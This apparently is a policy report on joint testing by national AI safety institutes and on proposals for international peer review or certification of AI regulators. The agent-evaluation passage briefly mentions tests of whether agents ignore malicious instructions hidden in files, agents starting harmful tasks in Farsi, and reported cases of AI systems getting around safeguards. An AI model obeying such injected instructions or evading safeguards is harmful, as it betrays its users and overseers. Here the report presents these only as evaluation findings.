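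A third model graded the answers first, and institute staff then checked its grades. The staff disagreed with the model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Usually, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful advice, and the grading model had accepted the answer because of the warning.

Human annotators also disagreed with one another. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer too vague to be useful in practice, while the French annotator thought it detailed enough. Canadian staff pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for piracy under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. The same questions can therefore measure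 different things in different countries.

The main results of the language tests came from Singapore's runs. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup changed the outcome, but the exercise mainly compared languages and judges, not institutes.

In the mid-2025 exercise, the members tested agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or did a harmless but risky job safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models passed about 46% and 23% of the time on average.

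These figures reflect both safety and skill. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Canadian staff noticed that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but did not finish it, because they struggled with the tools. The staff expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Marking was also harder than in the language tests. AI judges disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the judge, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

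The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the hacking tests. They agreed on a common starting point, then each changed different settings. When a model could use twice as much text, it solved almost no extra tasks. On one of the two sets of tasks, a keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The institutes could therefore have underestimated both models.

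Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves on one of their few clear results. In their analysis, making the output more random hurt model E and had little effect on model F. They reverse the two in their list of key findings, so someone who read only that list would adjust the wrong model. This is probably a labelling slip, but it was still in the version posted six months after the exercise.

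The best evidence on whether two governments would reach the same result comes from Singapore and South Korea. Their institutes agreed on 12 tasks, the marking criteria, three agents and an AI judge, then built their testing systems separately. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that, on the six tasks Singapore designed, one agent was both fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of South Korea's. Each institute did 60 runs, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

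The institutes agreed on which agent handled data most safely, but not on which was most capable. On the tasks South Korea designed, that agent also met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but another agent came first in South Korea's. A hospital looking for the most capable agent could therefore get different advice from two competent governments that had set out to run the same test.

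Some of the gap came from what each institute counted. Singapore left out runs that hit its length limit, including 8 of one agent's 60 runs on the South Korean tasks. It reported that this agent was fully correct in 65% of the remaining runs, compared with 50% of South Korea's runs. Counting those eight runs as failures would have lowered Singapore's figure to 57% and closed more than half of the gap. The two systems also differed in how they simulated the human user and in whether the agents worked with real online services or imitations.

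### Who does the testing

Members gain different experience from a joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports of the three exercises to list what each institute did. Singapore and the UK helped to lead all three and ran models in each. The reports do not record Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them.

Kenya's role did grow. In the language tests, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the agent tests they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and supplied the marking guide. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of the smaller participants' work and don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles.

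Some members also had to rely on outside experts. Australia had not yet set up its institute when it joined the language tests, and it drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and several specialist groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The United States did not take part in the agent tests, although the other members used hacking tasks that the US centre had adapted. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise as of October 2026.

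Their study is the closest thing to an outside review of the institutes. They looked at which offices helped design each test, which ran the models and which received credit in the reports. But as academics working from published reports, they could not ask an official why a test had stopped or who had edited a finding.

### Why shared methods are not yet peer review

The network's main product since the exercises is a testing guide, which members completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments. It tells them to decide first why they are testing, then choose suitable questions, keep records and look for faults in their own code. They should also check automated marking against human judgement on a sample of answers.

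The guide addresses the problem that arose in the pilot's reading test. Evaluators comparing models should always mark answers the same way, but they may vary the instructions if they want to measure each model's best performance.

The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards, so it does not cover most of what the members tested together in 2025. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the founders named this in 2024 as an area for shared approaches. Members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by AISI, the British institute.

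Peer reviewers would need something like this guide to judge whether an institute is competent. Suppose an institute reported that a model was poor at hacking, and visiting experts got a much higher score. Without an agreed method, the experts could not tell whether the institute had made a mistake or had reasonably used different instructions. At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, members agreed that evaluators should report enough for others to repeat their work, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. That would take a lot of detail, as the Singaporean and South Korean results show.

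But an institute can follow the guide fully and still lack independence. Its staff might run a sound test, only for a minister to suppress the result. The White House's reported order to the American centre to stop publishing would not have violated any of the guide's recommendations. To find such a problem, reviewers have to examine the institute itself, as an IRRS mission does with a nuclear regulator.

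| | IRRS mission | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| What is under review | A country's nuclear regulator and the laws behind it | AI models and ways of testing them |
| Standard | IAEA safety standards | Methods agreed for each exercise; since July 2026, a voluntary guide to automated tests |
| Self-assessment | The host answers a questionnaire and sends documents | None of the institutes themselves |
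| Team | Senior regulators from other countries, organised by the IAEA | Staff of the member institutes, who test a model together |
| Published findings | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices for the host | Scores and lessons about methods, with no verdict on any institute |
| Follow-up | A second mission, if the host asks for one | None, although later exercises use lessons from earlier ones |
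| Legal duty | None for most countries; EU members must invite a review every ten years | None |

Reviewers can assess some things without shared testing methods. For example, they could check who has the power to dismiss an institute's director before the members agree on how to grade a model's answers in Telugu. An institute could therefore host a review of its independence now, while the members continue to work on their methods.

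### A hypothetical review of the British institute

Suppose that Britain invited the Canadian, Japanese and Kenyan institutes to send two reviewers each to spend two weeks reviewing its AI Security Institute. This review is hypothetical, and no government is known to have proposed it. Kenya would represent countries that mostly use models built elsewhere. Canada shares intelligence with Britain through the Five Eyes alliance, so its reviewers could probably see more secret material than the others.

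The team would first need a standard. It could adapt the IAEA's rule that a regulator must be separate from bodies that promote the technology. For the testing, it could draw on AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations of companies' models, which covers access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. The British institute would answer a questionnaire based on this standard and send its documents two months before the visit.

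| Subject | Questions | Documents | What could stop the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who sets the budget, and could a minister cut it after an unwelcome finding? Do companies provide free use of models or computers? | Budgets for the past three years; records of free services from companies; letters about proposed cuts | Secrecy about spending on security work |
| Access agreements | Which unreleased models can the institute test, and for how long? Can the developer withdraw access or ask for changes to a report? | Agreements with developers; a list of requests that developers refused or delayed | Confidentiality clauses, which only the developer may be able to waive |
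| Publication | Who decides what to publish? Has anyone outside the testing team delayed or changed a report? | Drafts and published versions of the same report; a list of unpublished tests, with reasons | National security, especially in tests on weapons and hacking |
| Dismissal | Who can remove the director, and on what grounds? What happened when senior staff left? | The director's terms of appointment; rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs with developers | Staff privacy and confidential settlements |

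In the first week the reviewers would study these documents and interview people. They should talk to former employees, developers, independent researchers and members of Parliament as well as the institute's managers. The ministry's assurance that it never interferes would be weak evidence, like the assurances reviewers heard in India.

Reviewers could learn more by following a few real cases from start to finish. For a given model, they would check when the institute asked for access, when the developer agreed, what the testers found and when ministers heard about it. They would also compare the testers' first draft with the published report. If a serious warning in the draft was missing from the report, they would ask who removed it and why.

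In the second week the reviewers could test the institute's competence. They would choose a set of tasks and an open-weight model, so that no developer could block the test. The British institute and the three visiting ones would each run the model on the tasks separately. A difference of two or three points would not matter much. If one institute's score differed from the others by 20 points, the teams would compare their code, as they did in 2024.

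Company secrecy would cause the most trouble when reviewers ask to see access agreements. Developers that lend an institute an unreleased model do not want competitors to learn about it, and some may want to keep the terms private. The institute could show the reviewers its standard contract with the company's name removed. The reviewers could then see whether developers can edit reports, but not whether a powerful developer had negotiated better terms.

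National security would be a harder obstacle. Canada's own institute favours openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), but would withhold details of tests on weapons and hacking and of successful ways to trick a model. British officials would probably show such material only to the Canadian reviewers, if to anyone. They could still tell the whole team that a test had taken place, when ministers received the result and whether the developer then changed the model.

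Like an IRRS team, the reviewers could not force anyone to hand over a document, but they could publish a list of everything they had requested and not received. If the list showed that the institute had withheld every unpublished report, readers would know how much weight to give a favourable verdict on publication.

The team would probably recommend that Parliament establish the institute by law, and would have good reason to question its place in a ministry that promotes AI. The Canadian and Japanese reviewers might be reluctant to raise the second point because it would also apply to their own governments. Canada's institute is part of an industry ministry, and Japan's belongs to an agency under METI. An auditor or a data protection regulator on the team would find it easier to raise.

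### The case for building on the network

Few people outside the AI companies know how to test an advanced model, and many of them work for the network's members. A new body would have to recruit from the same small group. The members have also seen how a short text limit or a missing file can distort a score, which would help them spot weak work.

The institutes have also learned to trust one another with their mistakes. In the pilot, Singapore showed two other governments the code behind a faulty score, then let the network publish the old and new scores side by side. Nuclear regulators are often less open about their own errors.

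Working through the network would also be quick. Three institutes completed the pilot in about two months, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force ten years after the Chernobyl accident. A first review like the British one would need only an invitation and three willing institutes, so it could start without a treaty.

### The case against it

The members depend on the same few companies. They could run their joint exercises because they used models that anyone could download or pay to use, but most of them need the developer's consent to test a model before its release. A Japanese reviewer who criticised Anthropic's agreement with the British institute would know that Japan might soon want an agreement of its own. Adan and colleagues make the related point that researchers who rely on industry may avoid findings that could lose them access later. The EU AI Office is in a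 stronger position because it can demand access.

Some independent evaluators may soon work inside AI companies. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for these evaluators to have the same access as senior staff, control over their own reports and protection from retaliation. Companies could remove sensitive details, but only through a time-limited process. Embedded evaluators could discover, for example, that a developer had given a government institute a weaker version of a model. But they would check the developer, not the regulator. They would have no reason to find out whether a minister had shelved the institute's report, and their presence would not make the government's oversight any more independent.

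The network also has few members. The IAEA can choose reviewers from dozens of countries with experienced nuclear regulators, and its 2016 team in Japan came from 17 countries. If three AI institutes reviewed a fourth, only six would be left to provide uninvolved reviewers. Each institute would soon be reviewing others that had recently reviewed it or were about to. Most countries that use foreign models would have no part in the reviews, and neither would China.

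The members also have no mandate to review one another. They agreed in 2024 to cooperate on technical matters, and since December 2025 they have focused even more on measurement. The published plans for their next guide do not mention peer review. A government that disliked the idea could object that it had never agreed to such reviews, and the United States, which has resisted foreign checks on its AI industry, might well do so.

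The lack of a mandate need not prevent peer review, since most IRRS missions are voluntary too. Two or three institutes could begin without the others, as Singapore and South Korea did with their tests. The dependence on companies is a more serious problem, because the reviewers would share it with the institute under review and it would affect their judgement.

The network's members are well placed to judge one another's testing but less suited to judging one another's independence, since so many of them are part of a ministry. Auditors, data protection authorities and even nuclear regulators have more experience of assessing independence, and they do not need a developer's goodwill. Britain could invite a team drawn from both groups without waiting for the whole network to agree. As the network's coordinator, it could also more easily ask other members to do the same once it had published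 the findings on its own institute.

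## Proposals for an international body to check national AI oversight

A government that invites foreign reviewers, as Britain could, has usually decided already that it can accept their findings, and one with something to hide can choose not to invite them. Under several proposals for an international AI body, countries that failed or refused a check would lose trade or access to computer chips. Some of these proposals would have the body judge countries' laws and regulators, while others would have it inspect companies and data centres.

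### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for checking governments. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or blocs with their own AI rules. National regulators would still supervise companies, while the organization would check whether each jurisdiction had written agreed minimum standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

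As a penalty, member governments would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, says a few major countries could start the scheme and let others join later. The plan excludes systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

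To earn a certificate, a country might also have to put the trade bans into its own law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, other members might drop the rule, and the scheme might not survive.

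They suggest that the standards could, for example, require countries to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. An auditor applying these standards would check whether a regulator can grant and withdraw licences, but not who can dismiss the regulator's head. To test the regulator's independence, the organization would need another standard, like the IAEA's on keeping regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

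Certification would mainly supply the missing outside check, but it could also help receiving states influence foreign developers. Kenya, for example, has no power over a developer in California. If the United States held a certificate, Kenya would know that outsiders had examined the regulator that does. If the certificate were withdrawn, Kenya could join dozens of other countries in restricting the developer's service, which would affect the developer far more than a ban by Kenya alone.

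The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a chatbot from an uncertified country to design a car's brakes. More than a billion people use AI, so very few products will be made without it for long. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for tracing digital files but admit that software is harder to control than physical products. A narrower ban on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would probably still put a lot of pressure on a government.

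### Aviation safety audits

Trager and colleagues use aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each country's aviation authority and publishes how far the authority meets ICAO standards. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national governments can bar one from their airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign authorities itself. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and the FAA inspects their existing flights more closely.

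In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's safety rating because its aviation authority had too few qualified inspectors. The downgrade prevented Indian airlines from expanding in the valuable American market. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015, less than 15 months later. Foreign nuclear reviewers waited ten years for India to pass a law they had recommended, and no company lost business during the delay. Hiring inspectors is easier than passing a statute, so the penalty does not explain the whole difference.

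A penalty does not always work quickly. The FAA downgraded Thailand's rating in December 2015 and did not restore it until April 2025, although ICAO had withdrawn its own most serious warning in 2017.

Poorer countries can be badly affected. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues cite this as an example of the help ICAO can organise. The help resolved the safety concern that ICAO had raised, but the EU's ban was still in force in 2025. A country can fix the problems that international auditors found and still be shut out, because each large market makes its own decision.

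### Peer review with a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the rules, although no treaty requires it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this arrangement as a way for countries to align their domestic AI rules without first negotiating a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization among the bodies that monitor whole jurisdictions, and notes that such bodies sometimes check whether countries enforce the rules as well as adopt them.

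FATF's reviews, called mutual evaluations, work much like an IRRS mission. Experts from other countries study the host's laws, visit for about two weeks and write a report, which the members discuss and publish. The experts grade the country's laws against 40 recommendations and its results against 11 desired outcomes, such as whether it prosecutes money launderers. One recommendation requires the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments to be free of undue political, government or industry influence. FATF's reviewers thus already examine whether a government office is independent, a check that AI oversight lacks.

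An IRRS mission ends with advice, but a country that does badly in a mutual evaluation can end up on FATF's "grey list", with a public plan of what it must fix. FATF also keeps a "black list" for the worst cases, and asks its members to take measures against some of them. Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks and investors, who become more cautious about doing business there.

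Listing does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. It also found that many countries still struggled to make those laws work, so the gap between law and practice in nuclear regulation exists here too, even with the penalty of being listed.

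In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows to emerging and developing economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The true figure could be smaller, because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Even a fraction of that loss would exceed what most governments spend on the regulators in question.

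Rich countries have had less reason to fear being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In 2016 reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on finding out who really owns companies, but FATF did not list it. Poorer countries complained for years that they bore most of the burden. In 2024 FATF changed its rules so that it would normally give the least developed countries more time and list them only if they posed a significant risk.

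Some governments have also used FATF's rules for their own ends. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend non-profit staff facing terrorism charges. It presented the law as a response to FATF, which put Turkey on the grey list the next year anyway. An AI certifier would run a similar risk, since a government could pass a censorship law and call it compliance with an international AI standard.

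Trager and colleagues would let the International AI Organization monitor companies on a government's behalf, to spare poorer states some of the cost. The government would still have to impose any penalties, but it would not need its own testers. This would help a country such as Kenya, whose institute has depended on Singapore to run tests. But the organization would then certify countries partly on the basis of its own work. The proposal assigns monitoring and certification to separate branches, though both would answer to the same board.

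Trager and colleagues also rely on a study of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which found that trade and finance agreements were the most likely to achieve their aims. This only partly supports certification. A trade agreement may work because all its members want more trade, so its success does not prove that adding a trade penalty would make a safety agreement work. Hoffman and colleagues also found that enforcement provisions seemed to help, which is consistent with India's quick recovery of its aviation rating.

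### An agency backed by control of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, bases his proposal on the IAEA instead. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes an International AI Agency that would write common standards for the most advanced models, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and help more countries share in the technology.

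The agency would grow out of work that governments have already begun. The AI safety institutes would test new models and agree on methods, and international summits would turn these into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published the safety documents they promised and were following them. Later it could use encrypted signals from chips to detect large training runs without seeing what the chips were computing. On-site inspections of data centres would come last, and Belfield expects them to take a long time. The IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to agree its model inspection rules.

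The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield estimates that these make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so the controls would not affect phones or home computers. The companies that make the chips and the machines for producing them are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to take part. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

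Nuclear safeguards rest on a similar bargain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that states accept them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. But a country that only uses AI models built elsewhere might not need many advanced chips. Belfield's plan would therefore put the most pressure on countries that want to build large models or data centres, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He expects both to resent it.

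Belfield's agency would check governments to some extent, because it would have to decide which countries comply. He calls the difference between his agency and Trager's organization a spectrum. But his agency would judge compliance mainly by examining companies and their equipment. He writes that the IAEA monitors the safety of power plants to make sure that companies and states comply, although the IAEA conducts safety reviews only by invitation. An agency modelled on that description could inspect every large data centre in a country without checking whether a minister had suppressed the regulator's report.

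Gomes describes two further variants. One, which Robinson proposed in 2025, is a United Nations agency that would begin with talks between the United States and China and start work by 2028. The other would build the checks into the chips. A multilateral body would set the standards, the chips would confirm their owners' compliance, and auditors would step in if someone disputed the result. Owners who kept breaking the rules would lose their certification and could no longer connect to approved infrastructure.

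### Which of the IAEA's tools could work for AI

Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" concern the institution as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 IAEA safeguards tools and asked whether each could have an AI equivalent. The IAEA uses these tools to look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons, not to judge whether a country's safety regulator is competent or independent, so her results have little bearing on peer review.

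She discusses three tools in detail. She rates the first, a database of public information, as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts automatically, refreshes twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then check the labels. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission.

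Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA about trade that they have no duty to declare, and AI developers could likewise publish more about incidents and outside tests, but only if they were willing. The third tool is a complete list of the nuclear material at a site. For AI, the equivalent would be an inventory of the hardware in a data centre. She rates this low because it needs an international body with the power to demand the list, and no such body exists.

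The IAEA's main strength, in her account, is comparing what states declare with what inspectors find and what others publish. Peer reviewers could use the same method, though they don't need hardware inventories. A public database could also record when a government dismisses a regulator or stops it from publishing. It would have shown other countries the dismissal that the American report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety left out.

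| Design | Under examination | Examiner | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | A country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | A new International AI Organization | Members restrict imports and may withhold chips |
| Aviation audits | A country's aviation authority | ICAO, and some national authorities separately | Other countries can restrict its airlines |
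| FATF evaluations | A country's laws and offices against money laundering | Experts from other countries | Public listing; banks and investors become cautious |
| AI agency with a chips agreement (Belfield) | Companies and data centres, and whether countries meet common standards | A new International AI Agency | No large shipments of advanced chips |
| Checks built into chips (Gomes) | Owners of advanced chips | The chips, with auditors for disputed cases | Loss of certification and of access to approved infrastructure |
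| Safeguards tools adapted to AI (Krawec) | Mainly developers and data centre operators | Researchers at first, perhaps an international body later | None of its own |

### No agreed standard

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. ICAO has detailed technical standards that governments developed over decades, while two AI institutes that set out to run the same test in 2026 got quite different results. Belfield argued in 2024 that leading governments already agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply the missing evidence. Tests have since supplied a good deal of evidence, but they have not settled how much risk is acceptable. In June 2026, for example, the US government thought a method of bypassing a safeguard was grounds for a ban, while Anthropic thought the same method was a minor problem.

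FATF's history suggests that an AI certifier could begin by assessing a regulator's legal powers and add the quality of its testing later. FATF published its first recommendations in 1990 but began grading countries on how well their systems worked in practice only with its 2013 method. Starting with legal powers risks certifying a country that has a well-drafted law but a weak regulator.

### Secrecy

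Companies and their governments will not want foreigners to learn how the best models work. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and Trager and colleagues expect similar attempts in AI. This is one reason they propose leaving the supervision of companies to national regulators. International auditors would examine the regulators and would not need to see developers' code.

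They admit this does not solve the problem, because someone still has to keep the standards up to date. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold based on computing power would become far too lenient, but explaining this to the international organization would reveal the discovery to rivals. They suggest copying the IAEA, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. They expect this to help only in some cases.

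Auditing a regulator requires access to fewer secrets than inspecting a laboratory, but auditors who cannot read any of the regulator's test reports will struggle to judge whether its testers are competent.

### Speed

AI developers release new models every few months, but international bodies usually take years to reach agreement. In 2023, Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of the international organization they proposed within six months of a summit, but no such organization exists. Their example of a threshold is also dated, because the EU has since set its presumption of systemic risk at ten times as much computing.

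This problem affects the certification of regulators less than the certification of models, since a regulator's legal powers do not change with each model release. But its leadership can change quickly, as the American testing centre's did in 2026, so a five-year certificate could soon be misleading. ICAO has moved from occasional audits to continuous monitoring and can demand information from a country between visits. An AI certifier would need something similar, perhaps with an automatic review whenever a government dismissed the head of its regulator.

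### Refusal by the great powers

A scheme without the United States and China would leave out the regulators that matter most. Hatz reviews research on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Some of the scholars she cites think the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers saw restraint as in their interest, and that the main AI powers have not reached that point.

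Belfield thinks China would probably stay out of his proposed agency, or that US allies would exclude China for fear of espionage. The US government does not seem keen either. In September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

Trager and colleagues reply that willing countries could begin alone and that the most advanced AI states could have guaranteed seats on the board, as the leading nuclear states do at the IAEA. Guaranteed seats might attract the United States and China, but they would also give both governments influence over the audits of their own regulators.

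China and the United States have both accepted reviews of their regulators before. Each has hosted IRRS missions for nuclear safety, and FATF published evaluations of the United States in 2016 and of China in 2019. Neither government had to let foreigners inspect its secret facilities, which is a good reason to keep reviews of regulators separate from inspections of data centres. But neither kind of review was likely to bring a serious penalty for a country of that size.

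It is harder to say who would enforce a penalty against a great power. The United States does much of the enforcing in aviation, but in AI it would more often be the home state under review, and other countries have few alternatives to American and Chinese models. The EU is most likely to take its place as enforcer. Its data protection law already lets the European Commission decide whether a foreign country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. In deciding, the Commission must consider whether that country has an independent supervisor.

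In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the United States, partly because the American official who handled Europeans' complaints was not independent of the government. Two years later President Biden created a special review court, and in 2023 the Commission approved the country again. The United States thus changed one of its institutions in response to a foreign judgement about independence. American companies supported the change because they wanted the approval back, and the present administration is more hostile to European rules. Still, this is the closest existing equivalent to certifying a great power's oversight.

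### Open weights

Certificates and trade bans cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so proponents can only propose acting earlier. Trager and colleagues sketch licensing rules under which national regulators would learn about a model before its developer built it and could require security measures against unauthorised copying. Belfield's plan also focuses on the training run, which takes place in a few large data centres.

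Checks built into chips could cover some existing copies of AI models, because running a very large model for many users takes advanced hardware. They would not cover a compressed model on a home computer.

### What governments have proposed

Governments have become more interested in international oversight during 2026, but they have mostly discussed overseeing models and companies rather than national regulators. In 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts, according to UN India. In June 2026, the panel warned that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The panel gives all countries the same evidence about AI but does not assess how any country regulates it.

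The first meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, complained there that whole societies were being experimented on without a plan or their consent, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. GDN Online noted that the dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty. It did widen the discussion, however, as Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any talks about AI before.

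In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests. The oversight body could in principle examine regulators, but the leaders mainly asked for control of models.

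France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), its signers promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed at the launch, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The signers accepted outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens by stating a shared responsibility to build safe AI. The reported pledges do not include any review of regulators.

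Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron gave higher numbers, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His proposal borrows the idea of conditional market access from the certification proposals but applies it to developers instead of countries.

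At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, which Macron also addressed, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, which he compared with the makers of aircraft and nuclear technology (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but he did not ask for outside checks on regulators.

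The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, was more concerned with giving small states the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She thought buyers should make this a condition of the sale. A peer review of the American regulator would not give Barbados that power.

In July 2025 China proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would help countries share AI technology and align their rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by a Chinese-organised conference, presents the proposal as a contribution to a global system centred on the UN. The report also criticises countries that use export controls for strategic advantage. China would therefore probably oppose any certifier that punished failure by withholding chips. Experts on the two sides seem to disagree less than their governments do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the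 University of Cambridge, for example, co-led the Chinese conference's report and co-wrote the certification proposal.

As far as is known, none of these initiatives would have foreign experts examine a country's AI regulator. Guterres's framework is the clearest opportunity to add such reviews, because governments have yet to negotiate its contents. They could include mutual evaluations like FATF's alongside the planned help for national authorities. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start negotiating.
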